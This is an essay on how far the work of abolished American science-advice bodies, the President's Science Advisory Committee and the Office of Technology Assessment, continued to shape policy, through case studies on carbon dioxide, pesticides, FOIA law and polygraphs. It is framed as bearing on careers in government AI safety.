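# Does the work of abolished science-advice bodies outlast them, and what follows for government AI safety careers?

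## What would it mean for an advisory body's work to outlast it?

A science-advice body is an official group of experts that analyses technical questions for a government or legislature but does not make policy. Governments set up such bodies when they have to decide about things their own officials do not fully understand or do not describe impartially, and sometimes they later close them. The two best-known American cases are the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which advised presidents from 1957 until Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which analysed technology for Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Each left behind many reports and many well-placed former members and staff. It is hard to determine how much of that work continued to shape policy, partly because people mean quite different things when they say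 it "lasted".

A later administration or Congress could close a government body that works on AI safety (preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems) or take away its work. How much should that possibility count against accepting a job there?

### The President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957–1973

Harry Truman set up a small Science Advisory Committee in 1951 inside the Office of Defense Mobilization. In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellites, Dwight Eisenhower enlarged the committee, renamed it and moved it into the White House, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), a guide to the committee's papers. Its eighteen members were scientists and engineers who served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days a month under the president's full-time science adviser. They ran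 no programmes. *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to a 1974 book on science advice by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes their job as giving the president and the budget office independent advice that could offset the agencies' sometimes self-serving proposals. A chapter of the same book, *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, explains that a president would want outsiders for this because information moving up through a department passes many officials who can remove parts of it but few who can add anything useful.

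Panels did most of the work. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who served two terms on the committee, recalled in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that there were about a dozen at any one time, each with 10 to 15 people, typically including one or two PSAC members. A panel heard briefings from agencies, companies and outside scientists, wrote a report, and submitted it to the full committee, which passed it on to the president and the departments. The 1963 pesticides panel had three PSAC members, four university scientists, the head of an agricultural research station and a conservationist, and deliberated for eight months. Roughly half of the studies in the Eisenhower years dealt with national security. Some panels lasted for years. The strategic weapons panel sent the president a Top Secret memo before each budget, assessing the Army's latest plan for shooting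 down ballistic missiles. Garwin says the panel concluded every year that an enemy could defeat the system with countermeasures, changed tactics or sheer numbers.

The Nixon White House did not welcome this. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote on one aide's memo, "We must get PSAC out of strategy." In 1969 Nixon asked Congress to fund an antiballistic missile system called Safeguard, and a series of former PSAC members and former science advisers testified against it. PSAC members had asked Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, whether they should resign before giving Congress their personal views. DuBridge asked Nixon and reported that they should stay. Garwin also testified on the supersonic transport, an airliner project that the administration supported. Nixon had commissioned a review of the project from Garwin. A note in Primack and von Hippel's *Advising or Legitimizing*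 records that DuBridge told a congressman in 1970 that the White House would not release the review.

PSAC's members learned in the autumn of 1972 that they had been dismissed, at a meeting called to discuss how to improve relations with the president. Guyford Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation (the main federal funder of basic research), recounts in *In War and Peace* (2002) that he arrived late and met the physicist Luis Alvarez coming out, who told him, "We've been fired." The public announcement followed on 26 January 1973. Nixon's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* abolished the Office of Science and Technology, a staff office that had supported PSAC, but does not mention PSAC itself. Histories often conflate the two, though the Congressional Research Service's history *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017) distinguishes the outside advisers from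 the White House office. Nixon's stated reasons were a leaner White House and savings of over $2 million a year, including those from closing a space council. The office's civilian functions went to Stever's foundation. On military technology, Nixon intended to rely mainly on the Defense Department, whose proposals PSAC's panels had spent fifteen years checking.

Accounts differ on how far the public quarrel caused the closure. Garwin, who was a party to it, says only that it "probably contributed". Stever thinks it simplistic to blame the missile dispute. By Stever's account, the committee had been losing influence since John Kennedy's presidency, when the National Security Council built up a larger staff and took over the defence questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. Meanwhile, the science advisers' agenda spread to food, energy and the environment, where decisions depended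 more on politics and less on analysis. The membership list in the Physics History Network's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* is consistent with this change. Physicists dominate the early years, while the sociologist James Coleman and the political scientist Daniel Patrick Moynihan appear in the last ones. Garwin reports that in 1969 Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the national security adviser, told a PSAC panel that he had never heard of PSAC while in that job, although three of its panels were working intensively on the war and the committee met in the same building. PSAC had therefore lost much of its influence before it closed in 1973, which suggests that the year a body closes is a poor guide to when its influence ended.

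### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

The same disputes helped lead Congress to create OTA. Through the 1960s, members complained that they had to judge missiles, space programmes and aircraft on the word of the agencies that wanted money for them. Representative Charles Mosher said in the House debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The House passed the Technology Assessment Act by 256 votes to 118, and Nixon signed it on 13 October 1972, the same autumn that PSAC's members learned of their dismissal.

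The drafters took care to divide control of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its governing board had twelve voting members of Congress, six from each chamber and equally divided between the parties, and the director served as a non-voting member. The chair alternated between House and Senate. Committee chairmen requested most studies, and the board decided which ones went ahead. Peter Blair, an assistant director, described the procedure in a 1994 account included in *The OTA Legacy*, the archive that staff assembled as the office closed. A full assessment took 18 to 24 months and about $500,000 in direct costs. For each study, staff recruited a panel of experts and interested parties, hired contractors for particular analyses, held workshops, and sent drafts to as many as a hundred outside reviewers. They did not seek consensus among the panellists, and Blair remarked that if one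 had been available, Congress would probably not have asked for the study. The reports laid out options and the likely consequences of each, but seldom made recommendations.

OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) puts OTA's last full-year budget, for 1995, at $21.3 million. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, and temporary specialists brought the total to about 200.

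Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own offices. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, praised the "invaluable service" of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, could do the same work. Others objected to bias or delay. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, later wrote that too many reports came well after the decisions. The complaint about delay has some merit because assessments took a long time. The claim of duplication is weaker because neither of the other agencies then did studies of that depth. The historian Gregory Kunkle, in a 1995 article that OTA's staff put in their archive, argued that the office's design left it vulnerable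 whether or not it acted independently. In his account, Congress had punished OTA for independence, and its second director, who wanted to choose subjects rather than wait for requests, lasted barely a year. OTA then kept a low profile and served the committees, which made it more like the research service that critics said could replace it.

Legal existence alone is worth very little to an advisory body. The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995, with $3.6 million to wind up its affairs, but Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created it. The law still provides for a board, a director and an advisory council, so an appropriation and some appointments would revive the office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do this, but the final budget left the money out.

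### Six ways for work to last

An *embedded decision* is a law, rule or programme that officials adopted on a body's advice while the body existed and that is still in force after it closed. NASA is an obvious candidate for PSAC, since Stever counts its creation in 1958 among the early achievements of the White House scientists. Decisions like this last by inertia, because nobody has to reread the advice to keep them in force and undoing them takes effort.

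*Delayed uptake* means that officials adopt a body's advice after the body has closed. This route is more demanding, because someone has to remember or find the old report and also be in a position to act on it. *Citation without effect* is presumably far more common. It means that a lawyer, a journalist or a member of Congress uses a report as evidence or argument, but no decision changes.

A body's work can also outlast it through its *alumni*, the former members, panellists and staff who take what they learned to their next posts. Garwin, a PSAC alumnus, sat on the advisory panel for OTA's 1981 study of missile basing, so some of PSAC's experience with strategic weapons reached Congress eight years after Nixon removed PSAC from the White House. But alumni eventually retire, and they may have learned most of what they know before they joined.

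*Methods* can last when other institutions copy them. OTA's staff wrote in their closing archive that governments abroad had "widely imitated" the office. That is the agency's own account, written as it shut down, and foreign copies mainly benefit foreign legislatures rather than Congress, which had lost its own office.

The last thing that could survive is the *function*, the continuing service of answering new questions and updating old answers. A report can survive when the function does not. Suppose a legislature has a small office of water chemists. In 1990 they report that a common industrial solvent is unsafe in drinking water above a certain level, and the legislature writes that level into law. In 1993 it closes the office to save money. Ten years later the limit is still in force, courts cite the report, and a university keeps it online. But the factories have switched to a new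 solvent, which nobody has tested because that was the office's job. The report is still in use, but the function ended when the office closed, and the water may be no safer than it was before 1990.

OTA's staff spent the agency's last weeks putting more than 100,000 pages of reports and papers on CD-ROM. Roger Herdman, the final director, noted that the collection left out testimony and the memos and letters answering informal questions from Congress. Those documents recorded part of OTA's daily service, which could not itself be preserved. Even a report can be forgotten if no one keeps drawing attention to it. Primack and von Hippel mention a 1960 NASA paper that stressed keeping supersonic airliners quiet at take-off and landing, but everyone had forgotten it by the time the government chose the engines. They complained of temporary panels that "while committees come and go, the problems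 remain".

### Three tests of rising strength

Claims that a closed body still matters come in weaker and stronger forms. Three questions sort them, each harder to answer yes to than the one before:

1. Did people still use the work after the body closed?
2. Did that use change a decision?
3. Would officials have made the same decision without it?

Use is easy to show. An archive as large as OTA's will always have some readers, and when Representative Rush Holt, who was sympathetic to OTA, said in 2006 that many of its reports were still useful, that was at most evidence of use. For an embedded decision, the question of use is also easy to answer, because we can check whether the law or programme is still in force. The judgment then depends on the other two questions.

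Showing that an advisory body's work changed a decision requires identifying the decision, who read the report and when, and what they had planned to do before reading it. A mention in a speech or committee document is not enough, because politicians also quote experts to support choices they have already made.

The third question is about the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the body, or one person's work in it, had never existed. Nobody can observe this, and there is a general reason to doubt that the advice was decisive. Primack and von Hippel quote a National Academy of Sciences panel's observation that groups like PSAC usually took up a subject only once it had "already reached near-crisis proportions" or some gifted campaigner had seized on it. In such cases, other people were already pressing for action, and the advisers may have hastened or improved a decision that was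 coming anyway. That contribution can be valuable, but it deserves much less credit than the whole decision would.

The case is stronger where the advisers told a president something that nobody else with access was likely to say. PSAC's yearly memos on missile defence look like advice of this kind, since the Army had a system ready to deploy every year and good reason to recommend it. But such advice changes the outcome only if someone listens, and in 1969 Nixon still asked for Safeguard.

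## Did PSAC's analyses go on shaping policy after 1973?

Three pieces of advice from PSAC's years can be traced publicly past 1973. The best known today is a 1965 pollution report with an appendix on carbon dioxide, which historians have revived in arguments over the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. A 1963 report on pesticides preceded the federal restrictions on DDT. Richard Garwin's review of the supersonic transport, which the Nixon White House refused to release, led to a court ruling that judges still apply to White House offices.

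### The 1965 forecast

John Tukey, a Princeton mathematician, chaired the panel that produced the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). Eleven subpanels each wrote an appendix on one problem, such as sewers or solid waste. The oceanographer Roger Revelle led the subpanel on carbon dioxide. Its other members were the geochemists Wallace Broecker and Harmon Craig, Joseph Smagorinsky of the Weather Bureau, and Charles Keeling, who had been measuring the gas in the air since 1958. Their appendix takes up 22 of the report's roughly 300 pages, and the one on pest control is three times as long.

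Revelle's group began its forecast with United Nations figures on coal, oil and gas. From these it calculated that the world's fuel burning had released carbon dioxide equal to 0.45% of the amount already in the atmosphere each year between 1958 and 1962. Measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole showed the atmospheric amount rising by about 0.23% a year, so roughly half of what people released was staying in the air, while the ocean and living things took up the rest. The group assumed that this fraction would hold and tried different growth rates for fuel use. If the world went on burning fuel at the 1959 rate, the air in 2000 would contain about 14% more carbon dioxide than in the mid-19th century. If consumption grew by 5% a year, the increase would be about 30%. A United Nations energy forecast implied about 25%, and the group adopted that figure.

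The forecast was good, if slightly low. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa averaged about 370 parts per million in 2000. Air trapped in Antarctic ice puts the mid-19th-century level at 285 to 290, so the true increase was 28 to 30%. But in the front section of the report, the panel made a much bolder claim, that there would be 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000 "than at present". The air held about 320 parts per million in 1965, and 25% more would have been 400, a level it did not reach until about 2015. The actual rise between 1965 and 2000 was about 15%. The appendix's baseline is the fair one to use because the appendix contains the calculation, but the forecast as worded in the front section was wrong.

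The group was far less confident about what the extra carbon dioxide would do. Using a recent paper on the earth's radiation balance, they estimated that a 25% increase could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C, depending on how much water vapour the warmer air held. They thought the paper's method probably overstated the effect. They also noted that the world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960, when more than 40% of the increase in carbon dioxide from fuel had occurred, so other processes must have been at least partly hiding any warming. They wrote that a useful prediction was not yet possible, but that computer models might provide one within two or three years.

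They mostly recommended more research, and did not propose burning less coal or oil. They wanted the Weather Bureau and its partners to keep measuring carbon dioxide for at least several decades, and they wanted broader studies of how the ocean and living things absorb it, as well as research on deliberately cooling the planet. They estimated roughly that spreading small reflective particles over the ocean might change the earth's reflectivity by 1% for about $500 million a year, which they did not think excessive given the importance of climate.

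### Who noticed the appendix?

Three days after the report came out, Frank Ikard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, described its forecast to the institute's annual meeting and told members that time was running out to prevent catastrophic pollution. In *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I*, Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues (2023) trace later references to the report in scientific journals and congressional papers. In 1968, for example, Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, repeated the 25% figure in a public health journal.

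Historians differ over how much policymakers noticed the report. In their 1993 history of early US policy on climate research, David Hart and David Victor found that it made little impression. The document makes this plausible. In his covering letter, President Lyndon Johnson mentioned air, water and food but not carbon dioxide or climate, and gave the highest priority to training more scientists and engineers. The appendix also contained no recommendation that would have forced officials to choose between fuels or industries, so policymakers had little to accept or refuse.

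Oreskes and her co-authors have found evidence of much more activity in about a dozen archives. In a 2022 newspaper article, *The Supreme Court case that could limit the EPA's power to fight climate change*, Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues said that they had identified more than 100 congressional hearings in the 1960s at which witnesses or members discussed carbon dioxide, the greenhouse effect and climate. Some of these hearings were about the Clean Air Act of 1970, and others were about subjects such as deliberate weather modification, nuclear energy or supersonic aircraft. Readers cannot yet check the count, because the team reserved the hearings for a second article, which was still in preparation when Harvard Gazette's *Did lawmakers know role of fossil fuels in climate change during Clean Air Act era?* appeared in September 2024. Michael Burger, who directs a climate law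 centre at Columbia University and is not part of the team, said in Inside Climate News' *Memo to the Supreme Court* that the published part of the research adds breadth and depth to evidence that earlier scholars had found.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hart and Victor asked whether the report moved policymakers, while Oreskes and her colleagues mainly want to show that Congress knew about the problem. A senator can hear testimony on the greenhouse effect and do nothing about it. The number of hearings also measures how often the subject came up, not how often anyone used PSAC's report.

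There is less evidence that the report itself influenced Congress, but there is some. Oreskes and colleagues found that a House science subcommittee summarised it in 1966, highlighting the carbon dioxide subpanel and its request for measurements, and that it came up in Senate hearings on air pollution the same year. Congress clearly used the report, but it is harder to establish whether the report changed a decision. The most likely case is the 1970 Clean Air Act, which defines harm to public welfare to include effects on "climate". Its main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, warned the Senate that unchecked air pollution would "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes". If Muskie took that idea from PSAC, the report helped add a word that became important in American environmental law.

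But Muskie had other sources for it. The American Association for the Advancement of Science published its own report on air pollution in 1965, with a section on carbon dioxide, and Muskie received an article summarising it at least twice that year. His staff also kept a 1968 newsletter on carbon dioxide from the Conservation Foundation, a private body that had held a meeting of experts on it in March 1963, more than two years before PSAC's report. Keeling attended that meeting too. The closest known source for the act's wording is the first report of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. According to Oreskes and her colleagues, that report used almost identical language a few months before the act. One of the council's staff, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, had been a member of PSAC in 1965. This suggests a link to PSAC, but MacDonald did not need its report to know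 about the greenhouse effect.

Without the report, the same few scientists would still have been telling Congress much the same thing through other organisations, which weakens the case for its influence. The 1967 Air Quality Act may be better evidence, because it included money for research on carbon dioxide, as Revelle's group had requested. Oreskes and her colleagues mention this funding in their newspaper article but don't trace it to PSAC. The carbon dioxide measurements continue today, but they started seven years before the report.

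### Carbon dioxide in court

The Supreme Court made this history a legal question in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when it ruled by five votes to four that the Clean Air Act allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that when Congress passed the relevant provisions "the study of climate change was in its infancy". He relied on the law's broad definition of air pollution, which left room for changing circumstances. The majority did not claim that Congress had been thinking about global warming, so Massachusetts did not need the 1965 report to win.

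*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) made the history more useful. Chief Justice John Roberts held that EPA could not order power plants to use the "best system of emission reduction" when that system was something like a market in emission permits across the whole industry. When an agency claims authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance, it needs clear authorisation from Congress, and judges look at context and history to decide whether Congress gave it. Even Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, placed climate change among the problems that Congress in 1970 "knew it couldn't then know". On the evidence that Oreskes and her colleagues collected, Kagan was wrong. Revelle's group had called carbon dioxide "the invisible pollutant" in the heading of the first part of its appendix, and the House had a summary of the report four years before the act passed.

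This evidence would help a judge more with whether EPA may regulate carbon dioxide than with how, because Oreskes and her colleagues admit that the act contains no specific authorisation for a permit market. They also concede that in 1970 scientists could not say in detail what would happen or when, and that most were unwilling to recommend particular controls. Their work also leans toward advocacy. Oreskes began it about a decade ago at the suggestion of Jody Freeman, an environmental lawyer at Harvard, and presented a version to a Senate committee in June 2023. She told the Harvard Gazette that the justices were unlikely to change their minds after reading it but that lawyers might use it to rebut false claims. That is a reason to check the work carefully, though the documents are genuine and anyone can consult them.

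The current dispute is over the endangerment finding, EPA's 2009 conclusion that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks depended on it. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline, EPA proposed withdrawing the finding on 1 August 2025 and published the final repeal, along with the repeal of the vehicle standards, on 18 February 2026. EPA's main legal argument is that the Clean Air Act lets it regulate only pollutants that have immediate and direct effects on a local area or region. EPA also says that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone and that regulating them would be costly and futile. If the courts accept the first argument, later administrations could not use the act against greenhouse gases either.

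PSAC's report bears on that first argument. If the president's own advisers listed carbon dioxide alongside sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide in 1965, and described its effects as global, it is harder to maintain that "air pollution" in 1970 meant only local pollution. However, the government could also quote the report's front section, where the panel wrote that marked changes in climate might be "not controllable through local or even national efforts". This is close to what EPA now says about futility.

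It is unclear whether any comment or brief in this dispute cites the 1965 report. The most substantial comment against the repeal is probably the state attorneys general's *Endangerment Finding Comment* (2025), which is more than 200 pages long. Its headings on the legal question refer to the wording of the act, *Massachusetts* and laws that Congress passed later, but not to what Congress knew in 1970. This is sensible, because lawyers with a Supreme Court precedent on their side have little reason to begin with a 60-year-old appendix. The history would become more valuable if the justices reconsidered *Massachusetts*.

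That could take a long time. Health and environmental groups petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington on the day EPA published the repeal, and 24 states followed in March. On 22 April the court set dates for preliminary motions and said it would not schedule the main written arguments until it had dealt with those motions, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026). That blog post is by a supporter of the repeal, but it quotes the order. On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo part of its analysis. Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), another post hostile to the challengers, that by mid-August, six months after the first petition, the court had still not ruled on the motions or set a schedule.

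A plan to repeal the carbon limits on power plants had been waiting at the White House budget office since May. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, suggests that officials may have held it back to avoid an embarrassing contradiction. In a separate Supreme Court case, the Justice Department was preparing to argue that states and cities cannot act against oil companies over climate change because the Clean Air Act makes EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases. Meanwhile, EPA was saying that the act gives it no such role.

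A much newer advisory body has also played a part in the dispute, and its work has fared worse than PSAC's. Early in 2025 the Energy Department recruited five outside scientists to a Climate Working Group to criticise mainstream climate science, and EPA relied on the group's draft report when it proposed the repeal. Two environmental groups sued, and the department disbanded the group. In January 2026 a federal court declared that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and balanced membership. According to a motion by the challengers, quoted in Menton (2026), *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, EPA was claiming by the time of the final rule that it did not rely on the report. A report produced in breach of the rules for advisers is a poor basis for a regulation that has to survive in court. The 1965 report does not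 have this problem. It shows its calculations, and opponents today have to argue about what it means for the law.

Still, these are all uses of the report as evidence. The same is true of *Juliana v. United States*, a climate suit by young people in which the appeals judges mentioned the government's 1965 warning and then ordered the case dismissed. If a court someday upholds greenhouse gas regulation because Congress knew about carbon dioxide in 1970, and cites PSAC as proof, the report will have changed a decision more than half a century after it was written, but only as a historical document, since nobody now relies on Revelle's group to know that carbon dioxide is rising.

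### Pesticides

President Kennedy ordered his agencies to carry out the 1963 pesticides report, an advantage the carbon dioxide appendix lacked. Primack and von Hippel describe the report's origins in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*. In June 1962 *The New Yorker* began publishing Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which argued that DDT and similar chemicals were building up in animals and people, with effects that nobody had properly tested. Garwin handed out copies at the next PSAC meeting and urged the committee to investigate. Some months later, after Kennedy had expressed concern, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel.

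The advice already available to the government was poor. Two National Academy of Sciences committees, one of them on wildlife, had recently reported on pesticides, and Carson's critics cited their reports as the careful alternative to her book. The wildlife committee gave two pages to the losses caused by farming, although farmers were using an estimated three billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year. Its members could publish only what they all accepted, and some had close ties to the manufacturers or to the Agriculture Department. The department, which both promoted farming and regulated pesticides, was no more helpful. Its officials treated pesticides as something to accept or reject as a whole and would not discuss the drawbacks of particular chemicals with the PSAC panel.

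The panel could do little by itself. While it was still deliberating, Agriculture Department officials described a plan to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with a persistent chemical considerably more toxic than DDT, in the hope of wiping out a species of beetle. The panel objected strongly, but the department sprayed on schedule.

The panel recommended an orderly reduction in the use of persistent pesticides, with the goal of eliminating the toxic ones. It called for animal tests of long-term effects and said federal programmes should aim to control insects instead of eradicating whole species. Kennedy released the report on 15 May 1963 and announced that the agencies already had instructions to implement it. Primack and von Hippel credit this report and the 1965 pollution report with starting to move federal policy away from the mass eradication campaigns of the 1950s. They add that laboratory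 tests that resulted from the panel's recommendations showed that 2,4,5-T, a widely used herbicide, could cause birth defects.

Ending the commercial use of DDT took roughly another decade of pressure, much of it from the Environmental Defense Fund, a group of scientists and lawyers that took pesticide cases to court. The new EPA took over pesticide regulation in 1970, and in June 1972 its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, cancelled almost all remaining uses of DDT in the United States. The ban took effect at the end of that year, less than four weeks before the White House announced the end of PSAC, and is still in force.

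This passes the first test as an embedded decision. There is good evidence that it passes the second for the government's own spraying. The Agriculture Department had ignored the panel over Norfolk, but after Kennedy gave an order, the eradication programmes declined over the next few years. The link to the DDT ban is weaker. Ruckelshaus banned DDT after lawsuits and months of hearings, with evidence that scientists had gathered in the nine years since the report. Other people took these later steps, though PSAC's official backing for eliminating persistent pesticides presumably made them easier.

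The sequence of events weakly suggests that the restrictions would have come eventually without PSAC, but some years later, though this is hard to test. Carson deserves more of the credit than the panel does, and the panel itself wrote that people had generally been unaware of how toxic pesticides were before *Silent Spring*. But if Kennedy had had no PSAC to consult after the book came out, the Agriculture Department would have told him that existing practice was sound, and the academy's committees would have agreed. Carson's book would then have had all the official experts against it. Within a year, the panel gave it official support. Primack and von Hippel chose the case as an example of the advisory system at its best, so it is weak evidence of how PSAC's reports usually fared.

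### The supersonic transport report

Nixon's White House, by contrast, withheld Garwin's review of the supersonic transport. His panel, which worked for the Office of Science and Technology, advised the government in 1969 to stop funding the aircraft's development, but the administration went on asking Congress for the money. Gary Soucie, a conservationist, and another citizen sued for the review under the Freedom of Information Act, a law then a few years old that gives the public a right to federal agencies' records. The defendant was Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge as science adviser and head of the office.

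The trial judge dismissed the suit, ruling that the office was part of the president's staff and therefore not an agency. In April 1971, in *Soucie v. David*, the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, reasoning that a unit of the government is an agency if it has substantial independent authority to carry out specific functions. The Office of Science and Technology met that test because, besides advising the president, it had inherited from the National Science Foundation the job of evaluating federal research programmes. Its records were therefore subject to the act. The court sent the case back without ordering the review's release, so the trial judge could consider whether one of the act's exemptions applied. The administration released the document later that year.

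The report came too late to affect the decision. Congress had stopped funding the aircraft in March 1971, a few weeks before the ruling. Garwin may still have conveyed some of the panel's thinking to Congress in his testimony.

The ruling has lasted much better than the report. In 1974 Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act to cover the Executive Office of the President, and the House-Senate conference committee wrote that it intended the result in *Soucie*. The committee excluded the president's immediate staff and units whose only function is to advise and assist him. Courts have used this distinction ever since to decide which White House offices the act covers.

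Courts were still applying *Soucie* in 2025. That March a federal judge in Washington, Christopher Cooper, considered a request for records from the US DOGE Service, the White House office that President Trump had set up in January to cut spending and staff. The government said that the office only gave advice, but Cooper concluded that it was probably subject to the Freedom of Information Act because it appeared to meet the *Soucie* test of substantial independent authority. In June the Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow the fact-finding that Cooper had allowed, without deciding whether the office was an agency.

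So a dispute over a PSAC-era report does affect government decisions today, and it passes the first two tests more clearly than the carbon dioxide appendix does. But none of that influence comes from the report's advice. Judges who apply *Soucie* don't need to know what Garwin's panel thought about aircraft noise or the cost of tickets, and a secret report on fisheries would have raised the same legal question. The counterfactual effect is also weak, because someone else was bound to ask the courts before long whether the new act covered White House offices, though the judges might have drawn the line elsewhere if the defendant had been a different office.

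The line they did draw would not have opened PSAC's own files, because PSAC only gave advice. It also gives a president who wants confidential science advice a reason to give the advisers no other work.

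## Are OTA's reports still used, and do they change decisions?

OTA normally published its studies, so nobody had to sue for one, as Gary Soucie had for Garwin's review of the supersonic transport. Staff sent a summary of each assessment to every member of Congress, the Government Printing Office sold the full text, and commercial publishers often reprinted it. On the CD-ROMs it issued when it closed, OTA counted "the many items of legislation it influenced" as part of its legacy. The Congressional Research Service also credits OTA with helping to shape laws on national security, energy, the environment and health care.

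To check whether OTA's work changed decisions, we need to match a particular report to a particular decision. Four well-known candidates concern lie detectors, historic buildings, genetic tests at work and greenhouse gases. The evidence is good for lie detectors and gets steadily weaker through the rest of the list.

### How the reports stayed available

While OTA was open, a committee aide who half-remembered a study could call the office and ask its author what had changed since. After it closed in September 1995, aides had to find the report themselves and rely on the text alone. Finding it could be hard, because the title of a 300-page report often doesn't make clear what the report contains.

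The staff made the CD-ROMs to address this problem. The discs held the formal reports, background papers and contractors' papers, along with a full-text search tool, and the staff hoped they would "preserve the investment made in its work for future users". Few computers can read a CD-ROM today, but the collection is still easy to use because other people copied it to the web. Princeton University put the reports online, and its page for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* has both the full study and its separate chapters. The University of North Texas also keeps material from the discs in its web archive.

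The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, opened another archive in 2008. According to its *FAS Launches OTA Archive*, the archive had a new search engine and more than 720 reports and documents, many of them never before available to the public. The federation wanted Congress to bring OTA back, and the federation's president, Henry Kelly, had worked at OTA, so the archive was partly a campaign. Readers can still browse the reports by year, title and topic in the federation's *OTA Publications*, although the last entries on the site's blog date from February 2014.

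These archives matter when people cite OTA's reports or act on them later, but much less for decisions Congress made while OTA was still open, such as those on lie detectors and preservation.

### Lie detectors

A polygraph records a person's blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares the person's reactions to different questions to infer whether the person is lying, because the machine itself cannot detect a lie.

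In February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA how good the evidence for polygraph tests was. The question became urgent in March, when President Reagan authorised agencies to make employees take the tests during investigations into leaks of classified information. In October the Justice Department announced that agencies across the government could also use them to screen people with access to highly classified material. OTA published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) in November. It was a "technical memorandum", shorter than a full assessment, that reviewed existing research and surveyed federal agencies.

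The staff found ten studies of real cases and fourteen laboratory simulations that met minimum scientific standards. All of them tested the control question technique, which police commonly used. The examiner asks about the crime and also asks vague questions about past misdeeds that would make almost anyone uneasy. A stronger reaction to the questions about the crime counts as a sign of lying. The study's last chapter, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Conclusions*, gives these averages, with the range across studies in brackets:

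| Result | Real cases | Laboratory simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people correctly identified | 86.3% (70.6–98.6) | 63.7% (35.4–100) |
| Innocent people correctly identified | 76% (12.5–94.1) | 57.9% (32–91) |
| Innocent people called deceptive | 19.1% (0–75) | 14.1% (2–50.7) |
| Guilty people called truthful | 10.2% (0–29.4) | 10.4% (0–28.7) |

The remaining tests, about a quarter of those done in the laboratory, were inconclusive, and OTA counted them as failures. Results varied so much that OTA refused to give a single figure for the polygraph's accuracy. It concluded that examiners investigating a specific crime could detect deception better than chance, but with error rates that "could be considered significant".

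Screening employees and job applicants usually involves no particular crime and no short list of suspects, and examiners mostly used a simpler technique that researchers had hardly studied. The National Security Agency and the CIA offered three studies in support of the technique. One showed only that examiners tended to read the same charts in the same way. Another tested students on matters unrelated to national security and detected 75% of the deceptive answers. The third surveyed how productive the polygraph had been in background investigations, but did not measure whether its results were correct. The CIA said it also had classified research, which OTA did not review.

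OTA's staff also explained why screening would produce many false accusations even if the test were much better. Suppose that 50 people out of 1,000 are guilty and that the test is right 95% of the time. It will catch about 47 of the guilty people, but it will also flag about 47 of the 950 innocent ones, so half of the people it flags will be innocent. More generally, if a fraction *b* of the group is guilty and the test is right with probability *a*, the share of flagged people who are guilty is

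*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If only one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets, the test flags the leaker and about 50 innocent people, so about 2% of those flagged are leakers.

The House Committee on Government Operations gave the study its own section in a report on the government's growing reliance on polygraphs. But the lasting law that followed was about private employers, whom OTA had not been asked to study. By 1988 examiners were giving more than two million polygraph tests a year, most of them for private companies. *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' report on a bill to restrict the tests, estimated that 70% were for job applicants, 15% were random checks on existing staff, and only 15% concerned a specific incident.

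OTA had complained that earlier reviews of the polygraph did not separate its different uses. The committee quoted OTA's finding that there was very little evidence for screening, and its bill divided polygraph tests by use, as OTA had. The bill banned the tests where there was no good evidence that they worked and regulated them where there was some, in investigations of a particular loss.

This distinction was politically useful. In November 1987 the House passed a ban with exemptions for two industries, by 254 votes to 158. Associations of bankers, retailers, restaurants and railways opposed the House bill but endorsed the Senate's, which let any employer that met certain conditions use the test after a theft. The Senate bill's sponsors included Edward Kennedy, Orrin Hatch and Claiborne Pell, all of whom sat on OTA's governing board in its last years.

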